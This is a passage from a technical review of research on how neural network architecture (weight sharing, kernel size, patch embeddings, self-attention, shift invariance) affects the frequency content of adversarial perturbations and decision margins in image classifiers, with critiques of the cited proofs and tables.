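| Small kernel | Local-kernel convolutional | Locally connected |
| Kernel as wide as the image | Full-kernel convolutional | Fully connected |

Caro and colleagues built each architecture with one or three hidden layers, and with ReLU or no nonlinear function, for a total of sixteen networks per dataset. The hidden layers had 32 channels, or 3,072 units in the fully connected networks. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network for at least 40 epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. They tuned only the learning rate.

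They then attacked every test image, mainly using PGD with 1,000 steps and a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value. They also ran PGD under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ limits, the latter of which caps the sum of the absolute changes. Finally, they used two versions of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which searches along the decision boundary for a small adversarial perturbation.

They computed $\beta$ exactly for the linear networks. For the ReLU networks, they approximated it with the input gradient, after checking on the linear networks that the two methods agree up to a constant.

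Two numbers summarise each spectrum: the half-power frequency $f_{50}$, below which half of the energy lies, and the high-frequency share

$$\kappa_{\text{high}}(k)=\frac{\text{energy outside }[-k/2,\,k/2]}{\text{total energy}}.$$

They set $k=15$, which puts the cut-off at 7.5 cycles per image, a little under half the maximum of 16. They chose this value arbitrarily because they wanted only the trend.

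A network can have a high $f_{50}$ just because its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies, even if high frequencies don't dominate. On a 32 by 32 image, half of the 1,024 frequencies lie within about 12.8 cycles of zero, so a flat spectrum has an $f_{50}$ of about 12.8. This is much higher than the $f_{50}$ of a network that concentrates on the low frequencies of natural images.

### Few frequencies or many

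The results for full kernels agreed well with the theory. The $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients of $\beta$ changed with depth in the full-kernel networks, while the $\ell_2$ norm in the fully connected ones did not. Caro and colleagues found the same pattern in the perturbations and in ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

An early version of the preprint gives average $\ell_1$ norms for the Fourier coefficients of the perturbations on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_2$ norms were fairly similar, between 17 and 25, so a smaller number here mostly means that the energy sits in fewer frequencies:

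| Network | Linear, one hidden layer | Linear, three hidden layers | ReLU, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-kernel convolutional | 376 | 265 | 405 |
| Fully connected | 506 | 504 | 534 |
| Locally connected | not given | not given | 588 |
| Local-kernel convolutional | 556 | 550 | 665 |

Perturbations against the full-kernel networks used the fewest frequencies, and adding depth reduced the number further. Perturbations against the local-kernel networks used the most, even more than those against the fully connected networks. Weight sharing with small kernels therefore doesn't produce the sparse spectrum that the full-kernel theory describes. This agrees with Jagadeesan and colleagues' bounds, which show that a two-layer network with a small kernel is only weakly biased toward few frequencies.

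Caro and colleagues describe a tension between the two tendencies. In one linear network with three hidden layers and 32 channels, $\beta$ had more energy at low and high frequencies than in between. Widening the hidden layer of a local-kernel network from 3 channels to 32 also spread the perturbations' energy across more frequencies.

### Where the energy lies

On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the local-kernel convolutional networks had a higher $f_{50}$ than both the full-kernel convolutional networks and the locally connected networks, whose kernels were the same size as the local ones. Both differences appeared in the learned weights and in the perturbations. Caro and colleagues chart each value as an average over both depths and over linear and ReLU networks, so the order of the architectures is clearer than the size of the gaps. According to the preprint, the locally connected networks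 lacked high-frequency energy most clearly when they were deep.

The results were different on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the preprint, Caro and colleagues already reported that the CIFAR-10 findings carried over to CIFAR-100, which has similar image statistics, but not to MNIST. They attribute the difference to MNIST's lack of useful high-frequency information and conclude that architecture and dataset interact. In the abstract of the journal version, they nonetheless say that convolutional networks have higher-frequency perturbations whatever the training dataset. The experiments support this only for the three datasets of colour photographs.

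In a separate experiment, Caro and colleagues varied the kernel size from 3 by 3 pixels to 32 by 32, the full size of the image. To stay close to the theory, they used the linear networks from Gunasekar and colleagues' paper and trained them on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, so that the hidden layers could have as many channels as the input. Averaged over five networks, the share of energy above the cut-off rose as the kernels became smaller, and it rose more in networks with three hidden layers than in those with one.

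The spectrum also depended on the scale of the initial weights. In the early version, Caro and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of linear networks by 0.1, 1 or 10, and larger weights led to higher-frequency perturbations both with and without weight sharing. A fair comparison therefore requires networks that start at a comparable scale, but it isn't obvious what scale is comparable when one layer has a thousand times as many weights as the other.

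### How closely perturbations follow the learned weights

If attacks exploit what a network has learned, the frequencies that are strong in $\beta$ should also be strong in $\delta$. To test this, Caro and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two spectra. This correlation is 1 if the frequencies have the same order of strength in both spectra, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.50.

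That correlation is weak to moderate, and lower than a simple reading of the theory would suggest. In a linear network with one output, the most damaging $\ell_2$ perturbation is a scaled copy of $\beta$, so the correlation would be exactly 1. Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack only needs to change the predicted class, so it may use some of the learned features and ignore others.

The attack probably lowers the correlation too. PGD under a limit on each pixel uses only the sign of the gradient, which changes the spectrum. With ten classes, the perturbation also depends on the difference between the weights for two classes, and that pair varies between images. The correlations support the claim that perturbations reflect learned features to some extent, but inferring the spectrum of one from the spectrum of the other would be risky.

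### What the uncertainty principle implies

Caro and colleagues explain the effect of kernel size with the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. The principle limits how narrow the filter's spectrum can be, but it doesn't determine whether the energy lies at low or high frequencies.

Some very small kernels make this clear. Take a long row of pixels and divide the available frequencies into a lower and an upper half. The kernel 1, 1, 1, which adds up three neighbours, has energy proportional to $(1+2\cos\theta)^2$ at frequency $\theta$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 for a constant signal to $\pi$ for alternating pixels. Its share in the lower half is

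$$\frac{1}{3\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}(1+2\cos\theta)^2\,d\theta=\frac12+\frac{4}{3\pi}\approx 0.92.$$

The same calculation for other kernels gives:

| Kernel | Energy in the lower half |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (average of three pixels) | 92% |
| 1 (single spike) | 50% |
| 1, −1 (difference of two pixels) | 18% |
| 1, −1, 1 | 8% |

The three-pixel average is strongly low-frequency, and it is as wide as the 3 by 3 kernels common in practice. Reversing the sign of every second weight turns it into the last kernel in the table. This operation swaps the lower and upper halves of any kernel's spectrum without widening the kernel, so the uncertainty principle restricts low-frequency and high-frequency filters equally.

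The principle forces some energy into the upper half, but the amount falls quickly with width. A one-pixel kernel must have at least half its energy there. The minimum over all choices of weights is 18% for two pixels, 5% for three, 0.2% for five and about 0.01% for seven. The cut-off in the kernel-size experiment was close to the middle of the band, so the principle can't explain why the high-frequency share kept falling as kernels grew from 7 pixels to 32.

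Another difficulty is that the uncertainty principle applies to a 3 by 3 kernel whatever the network's input images. If it forced the learned weights towards high frequencies, it would do so on MNIST digits as well as photographs.

Another account seems more consistent with the results. A full-kernel network can adjust each frequency separately, and training may well concentrate its weights on the low frequencies, which are strong in natural images. A small kernel must treat neighbouring frequencies alike, as Tsuzuku and Sato observed, so the learned weights spread from low frequencies to higher ones. There are many more frequencies far from zero than close to it, so this spreading raises $f_{50}$ towards the value of a flat spectrum. The spreading would also explain the large $\ell_1$ norms of the perturbations against local-kernel networks. How far the weights spread would still depend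 on which frequencies help with the task.

### Gaps in the proof

For linear networks, Caro and colleagues state a theorem that smaller kernels lead to more high-frequency energy in $\beta$. The proof starts from an inequality in Ghobber and Jaming (2009), in *On uncertainty principles in the finite dimensional setting*. Let $S$ be a range of pixels, $\Omega$ the low frequencies, and $S^c$ and $\Omega^c$ everything outside them. For a filter $w$ with Fourier transform $\hat w$, Caro and colleagues use it in the form

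$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_{S^c}}{\lVert w\rVert}+\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert_{\Omega^c}}{\lVert w\rVert}\;\ge\;C(S,\Omega).$$

They argue that when the first term shrinks, the second must grow. That follows only if the sum was already at its minimum. Otherwise the first term can shrink while the second stays the same or shrinks too. For example, the kernel 1, 1 is narrower than the kernel 1, −1, 1, and it also has a smaller share of its energy in the upper half (18% instead of 92%).

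The next step extends the argument to a stack of layers. In a linear convolutional network the Fourier coefficients of the layers multiply. With $\kappa(\Omega,\cdot)$ for the norm of the low-frequency part divided by the total norm, the proof claims that

$$\kappa(\Omega,\beta)\;\le\;\prod_{l}\kappa(\Omega,w_l).$$

The justification is that when two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry, the norm of the result is at most the product of their norms. This bound does not carry over to these ratios, because the denominator, the total norm of $\beta$, is also at most the product of the layers' norms, and a smaller denominator makes the ratio larger.

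Two layers that each average three pixels give a counterexample. Each layer has 92% of its energy in the lower half of the band, so the inequality, expressed in energy, would limit their combined share to $0.92^2$, or about 85%. But the combined kernel, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, has about 99% of its energy there. Even a correct upper bound wouldn't show that the low-frequency share falls, because the bound can fall while the share stays the same.

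The example also shows that depth amplifies any frequency bias the layers have in common. Repeating a low-frequency filter makes the result more low-frequency, while applying the high-frequency difference filter (1, −1) twice instead of once reduces the share of energy in the lower half of the frequency range from 18% to 8%. This fits the finding that deeper networks had more high-frequency energy, provided their trained kernels were already biased toward high frequencies, but the theorem doesn't establish why they would be.

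Another problem is that the theorem's definition of $\beta$ includes the convolutional layers but leaves out the output layer. The output layer has a weight for every position in the image, so it can strengthen or weaken any frequency that reaches it.

Caro and colleagues' second result is that every possible $\beta$ requires a larger sum of squared weights when the kernel is smaller. This is correct if "larger" includes "equal", since a small kernel is a large one with zeros around it. For training to prefer high frequencies, though, the sum would have to rise more for low frequencies than for high ones as the kernel shrinks. Under Jagadeesan and colleagues' definition of this sum, a wave with 1 cycle across 64 pixels requires exactly as much as one with 31 cycles, whatever the kernel size.

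### Why locality can't explain the gap

Even a complete proof about kernel size would not explain why local-kernel convolutional and locally connected networks differ, because each filter in both networks covers the same number of pixels and obeys the same uncertainty principle. If locality alone raised the frequency, the two would have similar spectra. Caro and colleagues also conclude that small kernels are not sufficient and that weight sharing is also necessary.

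They offer no theory of what happens without weight sharing. The rule that frequencies multiply from layer to layer doesn't hold in that case, because a layer with different filters at different positions mixes frequencies.

The number of examples a network needs may be part of the answer. Fine patterns in photographs are faint, so a filter needs many examples to detect them reliably. A separate filter gets fewer examples than a shared one, as in Lahoti and colleagues' task. The locally connected network might therefore learn the strong, coarse patterns and miss many of the faint, fine ones. Nobody has tested this conjecture on these networks by varying the amount of training data.

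### Hiding the answer in the image

Measuring spectra indicates which frequencies a network uses, but not how easily it learns to use them. To find out, Caro and colleagues added a faint artificial signal to every CIFAR-10 image. Each class had its own signal, which appeared in both training and test images, so a network could classify every image correctly by learning the signals, without recognising any objects.

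In the earlier of two tests, they scattered the signal over a random 20% or 10% of all frequencies. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent over five runs:

| Network | No signal | Signal in 20% of frequencies | Signal in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| Full-kernel, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Full-kernel, ReLU | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
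| Local-kernel, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Local-kernel, ReLU | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

Halving the number of frequencies removed half of the signal. The fully connected and local-kernel networks did worse as a result, but the full-kernel networks did better. This is good evidence that full-kernel networks are biased towards few frequencies, with or without ReLU. The local-kernel networks still had the highest accuracy in both cases. Photographs are weakest at high frequencies, so a signal of constant strength stands out most there, which may have favoured networks sensitive to those frequencies.

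The later test confined the signal to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies and included locally connected networks. For each class, Caro and colleagues drew a random number for every frequency and colour, set all numbers outside the ring to zero, multiplied the rest by a strength $\epsilon$ and added them to the image's Fourier coefficients. The strength was 0.5 for low frequencies, 0.05 for medium and 0.0005 for high ones, to allow for the lower energy of images at higher frequencies. All the networks were linear:

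| Network | Hidden layers | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-kernel | 1 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-kernel | 3 | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Local-kernel | 1 | 41.8 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Local-kernel | 3 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

Every network could use the low-frequency signal. With the high-frequency signal and three hidden layers, the local-kernel network reached 98.5% accuracy, the locally connected network 54.7% and the full-kernel network 41.0%, barely above its accuracy without a signal. The preprint by Caro and colleagues also includes fully connected networks, which reached about 41% with the high-frequency signal at either depth.

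In the table, the signal raised accuracy by about 32 points for local-kernel networks, 7 for locally connected ones and 1 for full-kernel ones, averaged over both depths and the medium and high bands. The text of the journal version gives about 31, 13 and 1.5, but the 13 matches only the gain of the three-layer locally connected network in the high band. The table therefore supports a larger effect of weight sharing than Caro and colleagues claim.

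Most of that effect comes from the deeper networks. With one hidden layer, the local-kernel network gained 8 to 12 points and the locally connected one gained 4 to 6. With three hidden layers, the local-kernel network gained 52 to 56 points and the locally connected one gained 5 to 13. A plausible reason is that the factors of shared layers multiply, so three layers that each strengthen the ring slightly can together strengthen it a lot.

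Full-kernel networks multiply frequencies in the same way but hardly gained. This may be because they tend to select a few strong frequencies, while the signal was spread thinly over the whole ring. A small kernel responds similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so it can raise a large part of the ring at once. If so, the test measures both an architecture's preference for high frequencies and how well it suits a signal of this shape. Repeating the test with a signal at only two or three high frequencies would help separate the two.

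Caro and colleagues say these experiments show that the bias extends from linear to nonlinear networks. The test with scattered signals supports this for the preference for few frequencies. But that test had no locally connected networks, and the test with rings had no ReLU networks, so it is still untested whether removing weight sharing changes how readily a ReLU network learns high-frequency signals.

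### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Networks with shared weights also classify photographs better. In the early version of the preprint, the local-kernel ReLU network classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the locally connected one 54%. The difference in frequency might therefore come from how much each network had learned rather than directly from weight sharing.

The preprint contains some evidence for this possibility. Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at several stages of its training on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were mostly low-frequency early on and moved to higher frequencies as the network became more accurate. A locally connected network that had learned less might resemble a convolutional network from an earlier stage of training.

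The accuracies of the ReLU networks in the journal version's supplement show where this explanation could apply:

| ReLU network | Hidden layers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 77.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 10.5 |
| Full-kernel | 1 | 85.9 | 47.7 | 19.2 |
| Full-kernel | 3 | 86.3 | 51.7 | 22.2 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 82.4 | 53.8 | 22.5 |
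| Locally connected | 3 | 86.9 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Local-kernel | 1 | 83.2 | 59.7 | 29.0 |
| Local-kernel | 3 | 86.7 | 66.0 | 29.6 |

On both CIFAR datasets the local-kernel networks were the most accurate, so differences in accuracy could explain the differences in frequency. On SVHN, sharing changed accuracy by less than one point at either depth, yet Caro and colleagues still report lower-frequency perturbations for the locally connected networks. This is evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, but it is weakened because the $f_{50}$ values for SVHN also average in the linear networks. Those networks were only 24% to 29% accurate, not far above the 20% or so that a network would get by always naming the most common digit.

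The planted signals are better evidence that sharing itself matters. Without a signal, the linear networks with three hidden layers performed about equally, reaching 42.5% with sharing and 42.2% without. With the high-frequency signal, they differed by almost 44 points.

For the ReLU networks, one could stop training the convolutional network when it is as accurate as the locally connected one, then compare the two spectra. Caro and colleagues stopped a ResNet-18 at about 80% accuracy to compare it with vision transformers, but they did not use this method for the locally connected networks. But if shared weights raise accuracy partly by helping a network learn fine patterns, matching the networks on accuracy would also remove some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

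## Removing weight sharing in the first layer only

The small networks in Caro and colleagues' main comparison shared weights in either all or none of their hidden layers. In their preprint, Caro and colleagues also ran a narrower test on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer. Only its first layer reads pixels, so they could remove weight sharing there and keep it everywhere else.

### Patches as a convolution

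A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, lists the pixel values of each patch and multiplies each list by the same matrix. The resulting vector, called a token, represents the patch in the rest of the network. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that this step, the patch embedding, is a single convolution whose kernel size and stride both equal the patch width. *MSPE* (2024) mentions two exceptions, PVT and MViT, in which the stride is smaller than the kernel, so neighbouring patches overlap.

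The network then adds to each token a vector that encodes its patch's position. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) identifies the patches and these position vectors as the two parts of the design that favour locality. Most of the other operations either combine information from the whole image or process each token alone. They also apply the same weights to every token, so a transformer with an unshared patch embedding still shares most of its weights.

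### Separate weights for each patch

Caro and colleagues replaced the patch embedding with a locally connected layer of the same kernel size and stride, which gives each patch its own matrix. With patches 4 pixels wide, each number in a token takes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 weights, and all 64 patches of a 32 by 32 image share them. Without sharing, the layer needs 64 × 48 = 3,072 weights for each number in a token. The unshared total is the same for every patch width, because each pixel value belongs to exactly one patch. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10:

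| Patch width | Patches | Weights per token number, shared | Unshared | Increase | Accuracy, shared | Accuracy, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 256 | 12 | 3,072 | 256 times | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 48 | 3,072 | 64 times | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| 8 pixels | 16 | 192 | 3,072 | 16 times | 78.4% | 74.5% |

They then attacked the networks with PGD. At all three patch widths, the perturbations against the unshared version had a lower-frequency spectrum than those against the ordinary transformer.

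The pair with 4-pixel patches is the cleanest comparison because the two networks are almost equally accurate, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the shift. In the other two pairs, the unshared network is about four points less accurate, which may account for part of the shift.

Removing sharing lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with 2-pixel patches, not at all with the intermediate size, and by 3.9 points with 8-pixel patches. This pattern is a little odd, because if the main problem were that each separate matrix learns from fewer patches, the loss should be largest with 2-pixel patches and smallest with 8-pixel ones. Caro and colleagues report only one accuracy for each network, so chance differences between training runs could explain the pattern. They also publish the spectra only as curves, so the size of the frequency shift is uncertain.

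Removing weight sharing from the first layer of Elsayed and colleagues' small convolutional network lowered accuracy far more, by about 16 points on CIFAR-10. A transformer may lose less accuracy because every token can use information from every other token from the start, and because its position vectors already let the later layers treat patches differently.

Perturbations against the ResNet-18 had more high-frequency energy than those against the ordinary transformers at every patch width. Caro and colleagues say they stopped training the ResNet-18 near 80% accuracy, but their table lists it at 92%. The table may refer to a fully trained copy. If the spectrum came from the 92% network, the comparison would overstate the difference, because perturbations against the ResNet-18 moved to higher frequencies as its accuracy rose. The comparison between transformers with and without shared patch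 weights doesn't depend on the ResNet-18.

The text of the 2024 journal version omits the unshared transformer. A single search of preprints found no replication, but that isn't enough to rule one out. So far, the result rests on three pairs of networks, one dataset and one research group.

### Pretrained networks on ImageNet

In the journal version, Caro and colleagues instead compared pretrained ImageNet networks from timm, a public collection of image models. The half-power frequency of the perturbations was highest for purely convolutional networks, lower for transformers, and in between for hybrids of the two. For networks built from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, small stacks of fully connected layers), it was close to that of the hybrids. Among transformers, perturbations had more low-frequency energy with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel or 8-pixel patches. Smaller patches also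 led to higher frequencies on CIFAR-10.

None of this isolates weight sharing, because transformers share weights too, and pretrained networks also tend to differ in training data and augmentation.

The MLP networks are weak evidence against the idea that more weight sharing leads to higher frequencies. In the usual design, such as MLP-Mixer, the layers that combine patches have a separate weight for every pair of positions. These networks therefore share less than a transformer does, yet their perturbations had higher frequencies.

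Changing the patch width does not isolate the effect of weight sharing, because wider patches both enlarge the kernel and reduce the number of positions that reuse it. On a CIFAR-10 image, widening the patches from 2 pixels to 8 reduces the number of positions from 256 to 16. The experiment that gives each patch its own weights is more informative because it keeps the kernel size fixed.

### Self-attention as a smoothing filter

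There is another explanation for the low-frequency perturbations of transformers. In self-attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, each token's new value is a weighted average over all tokens:

$$z_j=\sum_i a_{ji}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ji}>0,\qquad \sum_i a_{ji}=1.$$

Here the network computes the vector $v_i$ from token $i$ and recomputes the weights $a_{ji}$ for each image. Averaging smooths out differences between tokens, so if the weights are equal, a row of tokens with values 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, while a row of identical values stays the same.

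Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured how the layers of a transformer on ImageNet change the high-frequency part of the feature maps. The attention layers almost always weakened it, except early in the network, where they strengthened it. The MLP layers between them also strengthened it. In a ResNet, the convolutions amplified high frequencies. Park and Kim therefore call self-attention a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass filter.

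*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. It argues that skip connections, MLP layers and several attention operations in parallel can only slow the loss of high frequencies, because they amplify all frequencies by the same factor. This is hard to reconcile with Park and Kim's measurement that MLP layers favour high frequencies, but on both accounts, attention should smooth the features in the deeper layers.

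Park and Kim also added random noise confined to one band of frequencies at a time. High-frequency noise reduced the accuracy of the ResNet but hardly affected the transformer, which was more vulnerable to low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks lose more accuracy than transformers when a low-pass filter removes fine texture from ImageNet photographs. In both tests, as in Caro and colleagues' spectra, high frequencies matter more for convolutional networks than for transformers, although neither test uses an adversarial attack.

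Attention could therefore explain much of the difference between transformers and convolutional networks, which Caro and colleagues attribute to convolution. Attention alone can't explain the difference between their two kinds of transformer, because both use the same attention.

The frequencies that Park and Kim measured are also defined on the grid of tokens, which is coarser than the grid of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image with 4-pixel patches has only 8 tokens in a row, so no pattern across the row can have more than 4 cycles. If an attacker adds stripes that alternate from one pixel column to the next, the highest-frequency pattern that the image can hold, every patch changes in the same way. A shared patch embedding then adds the same vector to every token. This change has zero frequency on the token grid, and for fixed attention weights the averaging passes it on at full strength.

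With separate matrices, the same stripes generally add a different vector to each token, and averaging can cancel part of the change. In principle, this also applies to coarse patterns. But later layers apply the same weights to all tokens, so training should favor matrices that produce similar vectors for patterns that matter to the task. The vectors might be similar for coarse patterns, which are strong in photographs, but not for fine ones, which are faint. The unshared transformer would then be less sensitive to fine patterns than the ordinary one. This would fit Caro and colleagues' result, though they didn't test this explanation.

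### Why the first layer might matter

A change to one layer could have a large effect on perturbations because of where that layer sits. To compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker works backwards through the network and passes through the first layer last. For a transformer with matrix $E_q$ for patch $q$, pixel values $x_q$ and token $z_q=E_qx_q$, this last step is

$$\nabla_{x_q}L=E_q^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_q}L.$$

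Within each patch, the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the first-layer filters, which are the rows of $E_q$. If those filters respond mostly to coarse patterns, the gradient will tend to be coarse too. It can still contain fine patterns, because a patch has 48 values and a weighted sum of 48 linearly independent filters can form any pattern.

Two studies examine the role of early layers in convolutional networks. Both keep weight sharing in every layer, so they are relevant to whether the first layer is an effective place to make a change, but they don't test removing weight sharing there.

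Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, asked which layers make an adversarially trained network robust. They trained a ResNet and a VGG network on CIFAR-10, froze the early layers, and retrained the later ones from scratch on ordinary images. Then they attacked the result with PGD at 8/255. The table gives the loss under attack, so lower is better. In each row, only the training of the frozen layers differs:

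| Frozen layers | Frozen part trained on ordinary images | Frozen part trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first convolution | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| ResNet, first five convolutions | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| VGG, first convolution | 63.6 | 41.6 |
| VGG, first two convolutions | 69.9 | 26.4 |
| VGG, first four convolutions | 64.0 | 15.4 |

The frozen part includes the batch normalisation after each convolution. With adversarial training throughout, the loss was 1.6 for the ResNet and 2.4 for the VGG network. A few early layers therefore account for much of the improvement in both networks, but the first layer made a clear difference only in the VGG network.

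The finding depends on measuring loss rather than accuracy. Adversarially training the first quarter of the ResNet did not improve accuracy. Bakiskan and colleagues argue that accuracy near zero can't distinguish a network that is wrong with 51% confidence from one that is wrong with 99% confidence. That is fair, but lowering a network's confidence in its wrong answers doesn't correct them. Their better evidence comes from a test in which they froze all but one layer of an adversarially trained network and retrained the remaining layer on ordinary images. Accuracy under attack changed much more when the retrained layer was an early one.

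They explain the pattern by how a perturbation grows through the network. At each layer, they measured the size of the change the perturbation caused relative to the size of the clean signal. In an ordinary network this ratio rose steeply over the early layers, and adversarial training kept it down. When they froze too many early layers after ordinary training, adversarial training of the rest failed and accuracy fell to chance. All the results come from single runs.

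Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (*First line of defense*, 2024) changed only the first layer and trained on ordinary images. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the kernels from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, raised the number of filters from 16 to 256, and added max pooling over 5 by 5 windows. This multiplied the number of weights in the layer by 400, from 432 to 172,800, a larger factor than removing sharing gives at any of Caro and colleagues' patch widths.

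The redesign greatly changed the perturbation's spectrum. In the ordinary network, the PGD perturbation was strong at high frequencies and remained so after the first layer. In the redesigned network, the first layer's output was almost entirely low-frequency. The PGD perturbation in the pixels was also concentrated at very low frequencies, so the new layer changed the attack itself as well as filtering it.

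Accuracy under PGD rose from 27.0% to 60.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. But the attack was very weak, with a limit of 1/255. At the more usual 8/255, the redesigned network classified 0.85% of images correctly under PGD and none under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

Suresh and colleagues also tested each of the three changes alone at 1/255. Accuracy under PGD was 45.5% with larger kernels, 45.4% with max pooling and 29.9% with more filters. They didn't report the spectra for each change separately. The larger kernels are a likely cause of the shift to low frequencies, since Caro and colleagues found that wider shared kernels had the same effect on the learned weights of linear networks. Max pooling may also contribute.

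## Shift invariance and the distance to the decision boundary, 2021 to 2026

The spectrum of a perturbation describes its shape but not how large it must be to change a network's answer. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied this size as the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the answer changes. They found that shift invariance can make this distance much smaller.

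### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

Let an image $x$ be a list of $d$ pixel values, with shifts that wrap around at the edges. A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has unit length, and compares it with a threshold $T$. Singla and colleagues call the classifier shift-invariant if it puts all shifts of each training image in the same class. They define the margin as the gap between the lowest score in the class above $T$ and the highest score in the class below it.

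Their theorem is that such a classifier can separate two classes only by mean brightness. Let $m(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i$, which is the mean brightness up to a constant factor. Over all $d$ shifts $x^s$ of an image, each pixel value visits each position once, so the average score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s} w\cdot x^{s}=m(w)\,m(x).$$

If every shift of image $x_1$ scores below $T$ and every shift of $x_2$ scores above it, then the average score over all shifts is below $T$ for $x_1$ and above $T$ for $x_2$. This gives $m(w)\,m(x_1)<T<m(w)\,m(x_2)$, which is impossible if the two images have the same average brightness. For example, no such classifier can tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones if both images have as many light pixels as dark ones.

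The same average limits the margin. The lowest score among the shifts of $x_2$ is at most their average, and the highest among the shifts of $x_1$ is at least theirs, so

$$\text{margin}\;\le\; m(w)\,\big(m(x_2)-m(x_1)\big)\;\le\; m(x_2)-m(x_1).$$

The last step holds because $m(w)$ is at most 1 for weights of length 1. It equals 1 only if all the weights are the same, so the classifier with the widest margin adds up the pixels.

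### One white dot and one black dot

Singla and colleagues apply this to what may be the simplest classification task. Each class has one image, either a white dot (value 1) or a black dot (value −1) on a grey background of zeros. The best classifier without shift invariance uses only the dot's pixel and has a margin of 2. If the classifier must be shift invariant, $m(x)$ is $1/\sqrt d$ for one image and $-1/\sqrt d$ for the other, so the margin is $2/\sqrt d$.

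The boundary lies halfway between the classes. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784, and the distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. For 224 by 224 pixels, the distance would be about 0.0045. To reach the boundary from the white dot, an attacker lowers every pixel by 1/784. With 256 brightness levels between black and white, this change is about a sixth of one level, so saving the picture in an ordinary format would erase it.

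Trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. Singla and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation. Against a fully connected network, the attack had to erase the dot, leaving a plain grey image, which took a perturbation of length close to 1. A perturbation of only about $1/\sqrt d$ was enough against a shift-invariant convolutional network, and the altered image still looked like a white dot.

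The two classifiers aren't quite comparable, because the invariant one has a harder task. It must recognise the dot in all 784 positions, while the classifier with a margin of 2 gives a score of zero if the dot moves. But the small margin comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary, not from the harder task alone. Any white-dot image is at least $\sqrt2$ away from any black-dot image, so a curved boundary could stay about 0.71 from all of them. One shift-invariant rule that achieves this adds the brightest and darkest pixel values and checks the sign of the sum.

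### Why wide networks draw a straight boundary here

Networks with ReLU can draw curved boundaries, so the theorem about linear classifiers doesn't explain why the trained convolutional network did so badly. Singla and colleagues filled this gap for infinitely wide networks with two layers and no biases, which behave like kernel regression. For the fully connected network, the similarity between images $z$ and $x$, with an angle $\phi$ between them, is

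$$k(z,x)=\frac1\pi\big(2\,z\cdot x\,(\pi-\phi)+\lVert z\rVert\lVert x\rVert\sin\phi\big).$$

If the two training images are $x$ and $-x$, the prediction for $z$ is proportional to $k(z,x)-k(z,-x)$. The angle between $z$ and $x$ is $\phi$ and the angle between $z$ and $-x$ is $\pi-\phi$. These have the same sine, so the nonlinear terms cancel and leave $2\,z\cdot x$. The decision boundary is therefore flat and as far from the two images as possible.

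A convolutional network that ends in a global average has a kernel $K$ that averages $k$ over all pairs of patches. The same cancellation happens in every pair. With $q$ pixels per patch, the sum comes to

$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

Only total brightness remains, and this holds for any image and its negative, not only for dots, provided the image's average isn't zero. Trained on a photograph and its negative, such a network would classify images by total brightness alone, regardless of the scene. But the cancellation depends on training on exactly these two images. With ordinary datasets the boundary is generally curved, and experiments are needed to determine whether invariance still does harm.

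### Experiments on real images

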